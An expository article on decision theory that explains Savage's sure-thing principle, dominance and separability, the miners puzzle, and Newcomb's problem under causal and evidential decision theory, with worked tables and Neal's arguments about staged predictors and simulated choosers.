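# Splitting a decision into cases: the sure-thing principle, prediction and counterfactual reasoning

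## What it means to split a decision into cases

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything that affects the outcome. One familiar method is to list the possible cases, find the best act in each, and choose the act that is best in all of them, if there is one. Much of the method's appeal is that the agent does not need to estimate how likely each case is. Philosophers and economists disagree about when the method is safe, and they disagree most about problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice.

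The statistician Leonard Savage (1972) illustrated the method in *Foundations of Statistics* (first published in 1954) with a businessman who is thinking of buying some property before a presidential election. The businessman believes the result affects how good a purchase it is. He asks himself whether he would buy if he knew the Republican was going to win, and finds that he would. He gets the same answer for the Democrat, so he buys without knowing who will win. Savage called the rule behind this reasoning the sure-thing principle. Informally, if a person would prefer one act to another knowing that some event occurs, and would also prefer it knowing that the event does not occur, then the person should prefer it without knowing whether the event occurs.

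Savage granted that the rule seldom settles a real decision, but he could think of almost no other principle outside logic that people accept so readily. Pearl (2016) argues in *The Sure-Thing Principle* that the rule does not follow from classical logic or the probability calculus, because it concerns acts, which combine differently from events that a person merely observes. Someone can therefore doubt the businessman's reasoning without contradicting himself, and that doubt needs an answer.

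### Acts, cases and outcomes

An act is an option open to the agent at the moment of choice. A case, or state, is a member of a partition, which is a set of possibilities exactly one of which is true. An act and a case together determine an outcome. Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and must decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten.

| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
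|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | Six-egg omelet, a saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, a saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg lost | Five-egg omelet |

Savage defines an act as a row of such a table, meaning a function that assigns an outcome to each case. He treats two acts with identical rows as the same act.

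The person drawing the table chooses how finely to divide the cases into columns. A cook who is unsure whether one bad egg spoils an omelet needs four columns, since each state of the egg now divides in two. "The brown egg is rotten" is one case for somebody who cares only about the one brown egg in a dozen, but it covers 2,048 cases for somebody who cares about all twelve eggs. The outcomes need as much care as the cases. Savage imagines a person who can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket before a picnic. If the outcome is just "owns a bathing suit", then whether it beats "owns a racket" depends on whether there is water at the picnic, and the table is of little use. The cells should contain outcomes like a swim with friends, or an afternoon on a beach with a racket and no use for it, because their ranking is the same in every column.

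Pearl notes that the sure-thing principle fails if the cases do not exclude each other. Suppose that there are three equally likely states, and that act *A* pays $2 less than act *B* in the first, $3 more in the second and $2 less in the third. Over all three states, *A* pays about 33 cents less on average. But *A* pays 50 cents more on average given that the first state does not hold, and also given that the third does not hold. At least one of those two conditions must be true, so someone who treated them as separate cases would wrongly choose *A*. The conditions overlap in the second state, the only one in which *A* pays more, so this reasoning counts that state twice.

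That calculation used expected value, the average value of an act's outcomes across the cases, weighted by each case's probability. Decision theorists disagree about which probability to use, and the discussion of Newcomb's problem below explains the two main answers.

### Dominance, the sure-thing principle and separability

Writers often run together three claims about reasoning by cases, and much of the later argument depends on keeping them apart.

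Dominance by cases is the simplest principle. One act dominates another if it has the better outcome in every case of a given partition. Under this principle, an agent should not choose an act that another dominates. To apply it, an agent needs only a finished table and a ranking of the outcomes in each column. In the omelet table, no act dominates another.

The sure-thing principle also applies when knowing which case holds leaves the outcome uncertain. Even given a Republican victory, the businessman doesn't know how his purchase will turn out, because rents may fall or the roof may leak. When he asks whether he would buy given that victory, he is comparing two gambles. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, use this remaining uncertainty to distinguish two kinds of reasoning. In dominance reasoning, knowing which case holds removes all uncertainty, whereas in the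 other kind the agent takes one event as given and weighs what is still uncertain. Savage had both in mind and formulated them as two separate postulates. Neither postulate implies the other, even for an agent who can rank all its acts consistently.

The businessman's story leaves out part of Savage's fuller statement of the principle, which also covers an act that is better in one case and no worse in the other. Suppose that an agent strictly prefers buying given a Republican win, and does not prefer staying out given a Democratic win. Then the agent should strictly prefer buying, provided that a Republican win is not virtually impossible.

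When two acts are equally rational in one of the cases, the agent can ignore that case. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, illustrates this version with a bet on whether the world ends tonight. If it does end, nobody will pay anybody, so taking the bet is exactly as rational as declining it. The agent may therefore suppose that the world goes on and ask which act is more rational on that supposition. More generally, if *A* and *B* are equally rational given not-*E*, then *A* is at least as rational as *B* if and only if it is at least as rational given *E*. Gallow limits this to events that the choice does not causally affect, which makes it a form of the causal sure-thing principle. He also states a weaker form that covers only acts that would lead to exactly the same outcome whenever *E* is false. Two quite different gambles may be equally good given not-*E*, and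 then only the stronger form lets the agent ignore that case.

Savage's postulate P2 resembles the weak form. He did not want to build his theory on the notion of "knowing that *B*", so he expressed a preference given *B* using only ordinary preferences between whole acts. He altered the two acts so that they have the same outcomes everywhere outside *B*, and then considered which one the agent prefers. P2 is the assumption that this preference does not depend on what those shared outcomes are. For example, if the sale will fall through under a Democrat anyway, the size of the lawyer's bill in that event should not affect whether the businessman wants to buy, so long as the bill is the same whether or not he decides to buy.

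Liu (2017), in *The Sure-Thing Principle and P2*, proves that P2 implies the sure-thing principle but not the reverse. His counterexample is abstract, but a simple case illustrates it. A coin toss will decide whether a guest gets tea or coffee, and she likes to know in advance which it will be. She is happy with tea on both heads and tails, or with coffee on both, but dislikes either mixture. So she prefers tea given heads if tails also brings tea, but not if tails brings coffee. P2 forbids this pattern. Liu's version of the sure-thing principle allows it, because he counts something as a preference given heads only if it holds whatever tails may bring. The guest has no such preferences, so the principle does not constrain her.

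Baccelli and Hartmann, by contrast, prove that P2 and case-by-case reasoning of the sure-thing kind are equivalent. The two results are compatible. Baccelli and Hartmann let the agent fix one arrangement for the rest of the table and test each case against it, and on this looser reading the guest does violate the principle. The two papers differ in how much they require for an agent to have a preference "given an event". Theories that allow for aversion to risk also differ from Savage on this point, and the usual examples are choices between gambles that the economist Maurice Allais devised.

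Suppose that the businessman can wait and decide after the election. He now has four plans: buy in either case, buy only if the Republican wins, buy only if the Democrat wins, or never buy. A policy is a complete plan of this sort, which assigns an act to every observation the agent might make. A branch is the part of the problem that follows one possible observation. Separability is the claim that the best choice in one branch can be found without considering what the agent would do in the others. If it is true, the businessman who has just seen the Republican win can decide whether to buy without considering what he would have done if the Democrat had won.

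Savage did not have to assume separability, because in his theory it follows from P2. Suppose a plan is at least as good as the other three and has the businessman buy if the Republican wins. Changing only that part cannot improve the plan, so by P2 buying is at least as good as not buying given a Republican win, whatever he does if the Democrat wins. The converse can be proved in the same way. This link may be why P2 and separability are so often treated as one idea.

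Dominance and the sure-thing principle concern facts that the agent does not know, whereas separability concerns observations that it has made or might make. An agent that cannot tell which column it is in must take the same act in all of them, but it can act differently after different observations. Someone could approve of the businessman's purchase before the election and still think that his best response to a Republican win depends on what he would have done after a Democratic one, for example because the seller had guessed his whole policy and set the price accordingly. Savage's table cannot represent a seller whose price depends on the buyer's policy.

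Savage thought of a policy as a single decision, taken in advance. He summed up this outlook as "Look before you leap", but thought it preposterous if carried to extremes, because nobody could choose a policy for a whole lifetime, or even for a game of chess. People separate out small problems and solve those, and Savage admitted he had no general criterion for where to divide them. If separability holds, it is one reason to expect that dividing a problem along its branches does no harm.

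### When different acts are best in different cases

The sure-thing principle applies to a pair of acts only when neither act is better in one case and worse in another. A puzzle about miners shows what happens when someone forgets this. In *Ifs and Oughts* (2010), Kolodny and MacFarlane take the puzzle from an unpublished work by Derek Parfit, who credits a 1980 book by Donald Regan. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and the rescuers do not know which. Flood water is coming, and the rescuers have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking one shaft sends all the water into the other. If the rescuers block neither, both shafts will half fill, and the lowest miner will drown.

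| Act | The miners are in A | The miners are in B |
|---|---|---|
| Block shaft A | All ten live | All ten die |
| Block shaft B | All ten die | All ten live |
| Block neither | One dies | One dies |

Clearly the rescuers should block neither. Yet it seems right that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it appears to follow that either the rescuers ought to block A or they ought to block B, which contradicts the obvious answer.

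Kolodny and MacFarlane conclude that the problem is modus ponens, the rule that leads from "if P then Q" and P to Q, which they think is not valid without exception for ordinary "if" sentences. Willer, in *A Remark on Iffy Oughts*, replies that the puzzle can be solved without rejecting modus ponens. A decision theorist can stay out of this dispute about the meaning of "if" and "ought", because the rescuers' reasoning is not an instance of the sure-thing principle. The principle requires comparing the same two acts in every case. Compared with blocking neither shaft, blocking A saves one more miner if the miners are in A and nine fewer if they are in B. Neither act is better in both cases, so the principle does not apply. The argument is tempting because "block a shaft" sounds like a single act that is best either way, but it covers two acts, each disastrous in one case. "Block the shaft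 with the miners in it" would be best in both cases, but the rescuers don't know enough to set out to do it.

Without the principle, the rescuers have to consider how much is at stake and how likely each case is. At even odds, five miners die on average if the rescuers block either shaft, and one dies if they block neither. Blocking A becomes the better act only once the chance that the miners are there passes 90 per cent. Kolodny and MacFarlane quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard's remark that knowing which act is best in each case gives only a ranking, while the right choice under uncertainty also depends on the sizes of the differences. They add the example of a driver at a blind crossing, who should slow down even when there is very probably no car coming. The advice would change if the danger were a mud puddle, even though the odds and the ranking of the outcomes could be the same.

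The omelet decision has the same structure. Breaking the egg into a saucer is second best whether the egg is good or rotten, but a careful cook may well do it.

### Newcomb's problem

Reasoning by cases gives no answer in the miners puzzle. In Newcomb's problem it gives a definite answer, which many people reject. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophy in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already guessed which the agent will choose, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if the guess was that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all this.

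Nozick's predictor is almost certainly right. We will use Gallow's less reliable one here. Given whichever act the agent chooses, the probability that the predictor foresaw it is 80 per cent.

| Act | Predicted: opaque box only | Predicted: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each column, so it dominates. But dominance depends on the partition, and the problem can also be split by whether the predictor is right. Taking only the opaque box then brings $1,000,000 if the predictor is right and nothing if not, while taking both brings $1,000 if the predictor is right and $1,001,000 if not. Neither act dominates under this partition. An argument from dominance therefore needs a reason to prefer the first partition, and the usual reason is that the agent's choice cannot change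 a prediction already made.

The two best-known decision theories both calculate an expected value from this table. Write *v*(*A*, *K*) for the value of doing act *A* in case *K*, and let the sums run over all the cases. Evidential decision theory (EDT) weights each case by its probability given the act:

*V*(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) · *v*(*A*, *K*)

Causal decision theory (CDT) uses cases that are causally independent of the act and weights each by its unconditional probability:

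*U*(*A*) = Σ P(*K*) · *v*(*A*, *K*)

The second formula is David Lewis's 1981 proposal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents it. There are several other versions of CDT, and they agree with it about Newcomb's problem.

Under the evidential formula, taking only the opaque box is worth 0.8 × $1,000,000, or $800,000, and taking both boxes is worth 0.2 × $1,001,000 plus 0.8 × $1,000, or $201,000. For the causal formula, let *q* be the agent's probability that the predictor predicted the agent would take only the opaque box. Taking only that box is then worth *q* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. An act that is better in every column always has the higher causal value, because the causal formula uses the same weights for both rows. The evidential formula uses separate weights for each row, so an act can be better in every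 column and still have the lower value, as taking both boxes does here by $599,000.

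## The causal view: cases are sound when the act cannot change them

A student is deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing is worth 10 to her, failing is worth 0, and the free time she would lose by studying is worth 1. She reasons that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass, and also if she is going to fail, so she decides not to study.

| Act | She passes | She fails |
|---|---|---|
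| Study | 9 | −1 |
| Do not study | 10 | 0 |

Every number in the table is right, and not studying is better by 1 in each column. But suppose she has a 90 per cent chance of passing if she studies and a 30 per cent chance if she doesn't. Studying is then worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 1, or 8, and not studying is worth 0.3 × 10, or 3. She ignored that studying makes her much more likely to pass.

Her two cases exclude each other and cover everything, so a partition is not enough to make reasoning by cases safe. The cases must also be independent of the acts. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of the online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, distinguishes three meanings of "independent". Cases are logically independent of the acts if every act could occur with every case. They are probabilistically independent if learning which act the agent does would not change the probability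 of any case, and causally independent if the act does not influence which case holds. The cases in the student's table are only logically independent of her acts. In Newcomb's problem the prediction is causally but not probabilistically independent of the choice, so it matters which of the two a theory requires, and CDT requires causal independence.

### Why equal probabilities are enough

The sure-thing principle follows from expected value whenever each case has the same probability under every act. Take two acts, *f* and *g*, and an event *E* that has probability *p* whichever of them the agent does. Write *f*(*E*) for the average value of *f* if *E* holds. The expected value of *f* is

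*p* · *f*(*E*) + (1 − *p*) · *f*(not-*E*)

and the formula for *g* has the same weights. Subtracting one from the other gives the advantage of *f*:

*p* · [*f*(*E*) − *g*(*E*)] + (1 − *p*) · [*f*(not-*E*) − *g*(not-*E*)]

If *f* is better in both cases, both brackets are positive. The weights cannot be negative and they add up to 1, so the sum is positive, and the agent can conclude that *f* is better overall without knowing *p*.

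Now suppose that *E* has probability *p* under *f* and a different probability *q* under *g*. The advantage of *f* then has a further term:

(*p* − *q*) · [*g*(*E*) − *g*(not-*E*)]

The further term is the value of making *E* more or less likely, which a case-by-case comparison leaves out. Let *f* be not studying and *E* be passing. Not studying is better by 1 in each case, but the further term is (0.3 − 0.9) × (9 + 1), or −6. The total is −5, which is the difference between 3 and 8. If studying raised her chance of passing by less than 10 percentage points, the further term would be too small to outweigh the advantage of 1, and she would be right not to study.

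### Blyth's game and Pearl's repair

Savage's businessman avoided this mistake because buying one property does not affect the result of a presidential election. Pearl retells a variation by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which the election is for mayor and the purchase would improve the Democrat's chances. Suppose also that a Democratic mayor would be a disaster for the city. Buying may then be a good deal once the result is known, whoever has won, but a terrible idea before the election because it could help the Democrat win.

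The mathematician Colin Blyth had already published a more surprising counterexample in 1972. He built it from what he named Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in each of two groups reverses in the combined data. The following table uses made-up numbers for 200 patients.

| | Mild illness | Severe illness | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 60 of 80 recovered (75%) | 4 of 20 recovered (20%) | 64 of 100 recovered (64%) |
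| Did not take it | 17 of 20 recovered (85%) | 24 of 80 recovered (30%) | 41 of 100 recovered (41%) |

Those who took the drug did worse among both the mild and the severe cases, but better overall, because most of them were only mildly ill.

Blyth turned data of this kind into a guessing game. The player draws patients' records at random, choosing whether to stop at the first patient who took the drug or the first who did not. The player then bets a dollar that this patient recovered. If the record is of a mild case, the player should prefer to have drawn from those who did not take the drug, since 85 per cent of mild cases recovered without it and 75 per cent with it. The same is true of a severe case. But a player who does not know how ill the patient was should draw from those who took the drug, and win 64 per cent of the time instead of 41.

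According to Pearl, Blyth recalled in 2015 that the game had worried Savage at first, but that Savage later denied it was a counterexample. Pearl thinks it is one, at least to the principle as Savage stated it in words. His repair is to add a condition. The principle applies to acts *f* and *g* and an event *B* only if

P(*B* | do(*f*)) = P(*B* | do(*g*))

P(*B* | do(*f*)) is the probability of *B* if the agent brings *f* about. It can differ from P(*B* | *f*), the probability of *B* for someone who only learns that *f* happened.

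Blyth's game fails the condition because the player's choice changes the chance of a mild case, which is 80 per cent when drawing from those who took the drug and 20 per cent when drawing from the others. Drawing from those who took the drug leaves the player 10 percentage points worse off whether or not the case is mild, but gains 33 points by making a mild case more likely, for an overall lead of 23. If both ways of drawing gave the same chance of a mild case, the weights would be equal, and by the derivation above the reversal could not happen.

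Jeffrey had proposed a stricter condition, that the cases be probabilistically independent of the acts. Pearl objects that this rules out too much, as the drug table shows. Suppose a new patient does not know how ill he is, and severity is the only relevant difference between the people who took the drug and those who did not. The mildly ill chose the drug more often, but taking it would not make him any less ill. Half of all the patients had a mild illness, so he should put his own chance of having a mild illness at 50 per cent whether or not he takes the drug. His chance of recovery is then 47.5 per cent with the drug and 57.5 per cent without it, and the sure-thing principle correctly implies that he should not take it. Under Jeffrey's condition he could not use the principle, because severity and taking the drug are correlated in the records.

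Pearl's condition concerns the sizes of the groups, and it allows an act to change the individuals within them. He illustrates this with a joke, often credited to the comedian Will Rogers, that the people who left Oklahoma for California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose three people in one state score 100, 110 and 120 on a test, and two people in another score 80 and 90. If the person who scored 100 moves, the first state's average rises from 110 to 115 and the second's from 85 to 90. The average of all five people is still 100, and both states' averages rose only because the move changed how many people each contained. Doctors see the same effect when better tests reclassify mildly ill people from healthy to sick. Average survival rises in both groups, though nobody's treatment has improved.

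### Dependency hypotheses

The student could have avoided her mistake by choosing better cases. What she does can affect whether she passes, but she cannot change how passing depends on studying. If we assume that studying never makes anybody fail, there are three possibilities, with probabilities of 30, 60 and 10 per cent.

| Act | She would pass either way | She would pass only if she studied | She would fail either way |
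|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 9 | 9 | −1 |
| Do not study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Neither act dominates now. Averaging over the three columns with the same weights for both rows gives 8 for studying and 3 for not studying, as before.

These columns are simple examples of what David Lewis called dependency hypotheses. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his 1981 theory, a dependency hypothesis is a maximally specific claim about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. These hypotheses are the cases *K* in the formula for CDT given earlier. The agent's acts cannot change which hypothesis is true, because each hypothesis already specifies what every act would bring about. CDT therefore gives a hypothesis the same weight for every act, so the derivation of the sure-thing principle works.

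Allan Gibbard and William Harper had reached a similar theory in 1978 by developing a suggestion that Robert Stalnaker made in a letter to Lewis. They weighted each case by the probability of a conditional, such as "if I studied, I would pass". In the table above, that conditional is true in the first two columns, so its probability is 90 per cent. The method has a problem with acts like tossing a coin. Perhaps it is true neither that the coin would land heads if tossed nor that it would land tails, in which case the probabilities of the two conditionals need not add up to 1. A dependency hypothesis can avoid this by including chances. The student might be certain of just one hypothesis, that studying would give her a 90 per cent chance of passing and not studying a 30 per cent chance. She would then average over passing and failing within that hypothesis and get 8 and 3 again.

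This choice of cases also settles which partition CDT uses in Newcomb's problem. The agent is sure that its choice cannot affect the prediction, so it gives positive probability to only two hypotheses: the opaque box would be full whatever the agent took, or it would be empty whatever the agent took. Under each, taking both boxes is better by $1,000. For CDT, splitting the problem by whether the predictor is right repeats the student's mistake, because the agent's choice affects which case holds. If the opaque box is full, taking it alone makes the prediction right, and taking both makes it wrong.

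*Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* contains an argument for the same answer. Suppose that a friend of the agent helped to fill the boxes and can send a secret signal with her advice. She will advise taking both boxes whether the opaque box is empty or full. The agent can therefore follow her advice without looking at the signal, and even without having such a friend. The rescuers in the miners puzzle, by contrast, know that a fully informed adviser would tell them to block one of the shafts, but they don't know which one.

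None of this requires the agent to estimate the probability that the box is full. In other problems CDT requires such estimates, and the act it recommends can change while the agent is deciding.

### Newcomb problems that someone could stage

Many philosophers discount Newcomb's problem as science fiction. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, replies that it looks fantastic only because people imagine a nearly infallible predictor. If the predictor is right with probability *R* whichever act the agent chooses, EDT favours one box as soon as

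*R* × $1,000,000 > $1,000 + (1 − *R*) × $1,000,000

which means whenever *R* is above 0.5005. A predictor only slightly better than a coin toss is enough to make EDT and CDT disagree.

Neal's predictor sorts people into categories. Four yes-or-no facts, such as whether somebody has taken a philosophy course or is under 180 centimetres tall, give sixteen categories, and the proportion of people who take one box is very unlikely to be the same in all of them. In one of his examples, 80 per cent of people belong to a category in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to one in which 55 per cent do. A predictor who always predicts the more common choice in each category is right about 73 per cent of one-boxers and 89 per cent of two-boxers. The predictor can instead be right about 77 per cent of both groups by predicting one box for everyone in the smaller category and for a random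 14 per cent of the larger one.

The predictor would need to know how people in each category really choose. Neal doubts that asking them would work, since people often choose differently from how they said they would when the money is real. He imagines an unscrupulous predictor who stages the choice for a large sample of people, lies to them about how accurate the predictions are, and tries other figures until the advertised accuracy matches what the data can support. There is some evidence that choices are predictable enough. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky gave 40 people a Newcomb-like choice after a series of other games, and found afterwards that a simple rule based on the earlier games would have been right about 70 per cent of the time. Neal points out that the rule's true accuracy is probably lower, because Shafir and Tversky picked it using the same 40 people.

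It is harder to ensure that the person choosing believes the accuracy applies to her. Neal discusses a game show on which an oracle asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that such students nearly always take both boxes. She can therefore work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty, so she should take both even according to EDT. Neal calculates that the problem remains intact if people do not know their own category, which might be the case if it depended on brain volume or a gene. The problem remains nearly intact in many cases where people know their category but have little idea how its members choose. For example, if the overall accuracy is 70 per cent and two categories hold 60 and 40 per cent of the population, a person in the larger category should estimate the accuracy for herself at about 73 per cent, and a person in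 the smaller at about 66 per cent.

Real people know much more about themselves than this, and Neal regards such private knowledge as the biggest threat to his scenarios. He only needs the scenarios to be easy to imagine without magic or future technology, so that no one has an excuse for not saying what the right choice would be. He does not claim that anyone will run one.

He thinks taking both boxes is right, and he argues for it with an impersonal version of the problem. Here the predictor makes the same prediction for everybody. The opaque boxes are all full if most people would take one box, and all empty if most would take both. Suppose people learn that the share who take one box is either 80 per cent or 20 per cent, and think these equally likely. Someone who takes one box and considers herself typical should then be 80 per cent confident that most people do the same and that her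 box is full. EDT therefore seems to recommend taking one box, as in the original problem.

In the impersonal problem, either everyone in a population has a full opaque box or everyone has an empty one, so those who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who take one. Defenders of taking one box often point out that people who do so generally leave richer, but this is false within any one such population.

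An evidentialist can answer that this comparison includes too few people. If there are two towns of equal size, one where 80 per cent take one box and one where 20 per cent do, then one-boxers across both towns average $800,000 and two-boxers average $201,000. These are exactly EDT's figures for the original problem with an 80 per cent accurate predictor. Neal concedes a similar point about groups of people who play the prisoner's dilemma, but he answers that nobody controls which group they belong to. The same answer could be given here. The impersonal problem therefore makes the causal structure easier to see, but evidentialists already accepted that structure.

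Neal gives another argument for taking both boxes in the original problem. He describes a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in their religion, the books they have read and the food they eat. A predictor there is right 80 per cent of the time, and nobody else knows how the predictions are made. The predictor might be using church membership lists, or everybody's bowling scores. Neal thinks that if a resident discovered exactly which influences linked her choice to the prediction, she would clearly see that she should take both boxes. Since this holds whichever influences she might discover, he concludes that she should take both without discovering any of them.

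That last step itself uses the sure-thing principle, with the possible causal stories as the cases. The philosopher Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of reasoning. The resident's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the discovery, so he thinks it is consistent to prefer one box before it and both boxes after. Neal's scenarios are therefore a better answer to the complaint that Newcomb's problem is unrealistic than to somebody who already takes one box.

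### Near-perfect prediction and the simulated chooser

Neal argues that sorting people into categories cannot predict their choices with 99.99 per cent accuracy. Some people change their minds repeatedly, and their final choice may depend on whether they recall a certain memory or a pencil breaks during a calculation. He argues that a predictor could foresee such choices only by scanning the person's brain and simulating in detail both her thoughts and the room she is sitting in. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which anything that carries out the right processes has a mind, whatever it is made of. On that view, the simulated person would be conscious. She would remember the same life and see the same two boxes, and she would not know that she was a simulation.

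The chooser therefore cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. In the table below, every payoff goes to the real person.

| Act | Real, and the box is full | Real, and the box is empty | Simulated, and the real person takes one box | Simulated, and the real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

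If she is real, taking one box loses $1,000, as usual. But if she is the simulation, the predictor has not filled the box yet and will act on her choice. Taking one box then causes the real person to receive an extra $1,000,000. The dependency hypotheses now include some in which the contents of the box do depend on what she does, so taking both boxes no longer dominates. If she gives each possibility a probability of one half, CDT values taking one box more highly by

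½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

EDT also recommends one box, so the two theories no longer disagree. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had published the basic idea in 2005, and Neal in 2006. Neal now concludes from it that a strong intuition in favour of one box, when prediction is almost perfect, is not evidence against CDT.

CDT still treats the real person and the simulation as two choosers, each of whom affects different things. Neal illustrates this with a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts the choice most of them make. The best plan is for the real person and each simulation to take both boxes with a probability of about 1 in 6,000. A single simulation that does so will be outvoted, while the real person occasionally collects the extra $1,000. This plan gains an average of eight cents over always taking one box, but an agent who thought all her copies must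 act alike could not get that gain.

Neal's argument depends on the claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation, which a critic might question. Somebody who has defended taking two boxes for thirty years is easy to predict from her publications, so a predictor could reach 99.99 per cent accuracy by admitting only people with settled opinions. But such a person usually knows her own opinions. Like the contestant on the game show, she could infer before choosing that her box was empty, and EDT and CDT would again agree. To avoid this, the critic would have to describe people whose choices an outsider can predict almost perfectly but who are themselves unsure what they will choose.

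Simulation may also be impossible. Quantum physics does not allow an exact copy of an unknown state, and nobody knows whether a rougher copy would reproduce a person's decisions. Neal suspects that for some people it would not. If simulation is impossible, so are near-perfect predictions of human choices, but this does not undermine his claim about what CDT would recommend if the simulation existed.

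A more direct objection is that a simulation might have no experiences. In that case, anyone who is conscious can infer that she is real, and Neal agrees that CDT would then tell her to take both boxes. But she would have to be very sure that simulations have no experiences, because CDT favours taking one box if the chance that she is the simulation is above roughly one in a thousand. Someone who gives functionalism a probability of 1 per cent, and divides that equally between being real and being simulated, puts the chance that she is the simulation at one in two hundred. Relying on the inference is also awkward because an accurate simulation would reason the same way, conclude that it was real, and choose both boxes, so the real person would find the opaque box empty.

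Neal raises the worry that this is no longer Newcomb's problem. In the standard version, the agent knows the setup, including that the boxes are already full or empty, and a person who may be a simulation does not know that. He is willing to accept this. He thinks that if the rules allow uncertainty about who one is, CDT takes one box, and if they don't, Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction cannot exist. But he may not have explained away the intuition that one should take one box. Many people favour one box without ever thinking that they might be a simulation, and many favour it when the predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time.

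The calculation also assumes that the simulated person wants the real one to be rich. She will receive no money herself, and the predictor will presumably switch her off soon after she decides. If she cares only about what happens to her, her choice matters to her only if she is real, so she should choose as if she were, and CDT again recommends both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre that she would not care about somebody with almost identical thoughts, especially when she cannot tell which of the two she is. He adds that people change from minute to minute and still care about their future selves. But the real person is not the simulation's future self. Neal's conditions for the standard problem also specify that participants care only about the money they themselves obtain, so a simulated participant has no reason to prefer either act.

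## The evidential view: cases must be weighted by what the act indicates

CDT makes reasoning by cases safe by restricting which cases an agent may use, while EDT allows any partition and adjusts the weights instead. The student deciding whether to study could keep her two original columns, passing and failing, and weight them at 90 and 10 per cent if she studies and at 30 and 70 per cent if she does not. This gives 8 for studying and 3 for not studying, the same values she got from the dependency hypotheses.

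The theory comes from Richard Jeffrey's 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*, which treats acts, cases and outcomes as propositions. The value of a proposition is how well the agent would expect things to go if they learned it was true, so an act is worth as much as the news that the agent will do it. Gallow's *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* cites "you make the news" as Jeffrey's reason for treating the choice of an act like a preference for a piece of news.

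### One value under every partition

Let *w* stand for a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could be, and let *D*(*w*) be how good the agent thinks that world is. If there are finitely many worlds, the value of an act *A* is

*V*(*A*) = Σ P(*w* | *A*) · *D*(*w*)

This formula does not mention cases. To bring them in, take any partition and let *v*(*A*, *K*) be the average value of the worlds in which *A* and *K* are both true. Then

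*V*(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) · *v*(*A*, *K*)

which is the evidential formula given earlier. The two agree because each world belongs to exactly one case. Inside its case, a world has the weight P(*w* | *A* and *K*), and the case itself has the weight P(*K* | *A*). Multiplying the two gives P(*w* | *A*), whichever case the world was in. Redrawing the cases therefore changes the order of the addition but not the total.

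Newcomb's problem has two obvious partitions. With a predictor who is right 80 per cent of the time, they give the following sums.

| Act | Cases: the box is full, the box is empty | Cases: the predictor is right, the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $800,000 | 0.8 × $1,000,000 + 0.2 × $0 = $800,000 |
| Take both boxes | 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000 | 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $1,001,000 = $201,000 |

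If the agent used the same weights for both rows, the partitions would conflict. Splitting by what is in the box would favour taking both boxes by $1,000, and splitting by whether the predictor is right would favour taking one box by $599,000. A theory with fixed weights therefore needs a rule for choosing the partition, and CDT's rule relies on causal influence. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers it an advantage of EDT that it does not use this idea, which Bertrand Russell thought so confused that philosophers should stop using the word "cause".

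An agent can even use the outcomes as the cases. The textbook's example is a choice between £10 for certain and a coin toss that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails. Nobody will toss the coin if the agent takes the £10, so it is unclear what "the coin lands heads" would mean in that row of a table. Under EDT, the agent only has to ask how likely each payment is given each act. The toss is worth half of £20, which is £10.

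### Why EDT violates the causal sure-thing principle

Let *E* be the event that the opaque box is full. The agent's choice has no causal effect on *E*, so the causal sure-thing principle applies. An agent who follows EDT prefers taking both boxes given that the opaque box is full, and also given that it is empty, because taking both brings $1,000 more in either case. The principle then requires the agent to prefer both when they do not know what is in the box. But under EDT the expected payoff is $800,000 for taking one box and $201,000 for taking both, so the agent prefers one.

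The formula from the previous section, with its further term for a difference in probability, locates the reversal. Taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in each case. The probability of a full box is 0.2 given that the agent takes both and 0.8 given that it takes one, and a full box is worth $1,000,000 to someone who takes one. The total is

$1,000 + (0.2 − 0.8) × $1,000,000 = −$599,000

The student was wrong to leave out this second term. In Newcomb's problem, however, it should be left out according to CDT, because the choice does not change what is in the box.

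Gallow separates the two kinds of weight that EDT combines. Let *K* now cover only the facts that the act cannot influence, and let *C* cover the facts that it can. The evidential value is then

*V*(*A*) = Σ P(*K* | *A*) · Σ P(*C* | *K* and *A*) · *v*(*A*, *K*, *C*)

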